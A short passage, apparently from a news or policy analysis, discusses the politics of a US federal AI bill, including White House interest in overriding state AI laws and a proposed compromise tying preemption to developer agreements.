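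Trump would probably sign only in exchange for something, and the White House most wants to override state AI laws. The July bill offered part of that, but the rewrite removes much of it, which satisfies the safety groups and leaves Democrats with less to offer. One possible compromise is to override state laws only for developers that sign an agreement and keep it. A company that broke its terms would again be subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which would give the states a reason to watch for breaches.
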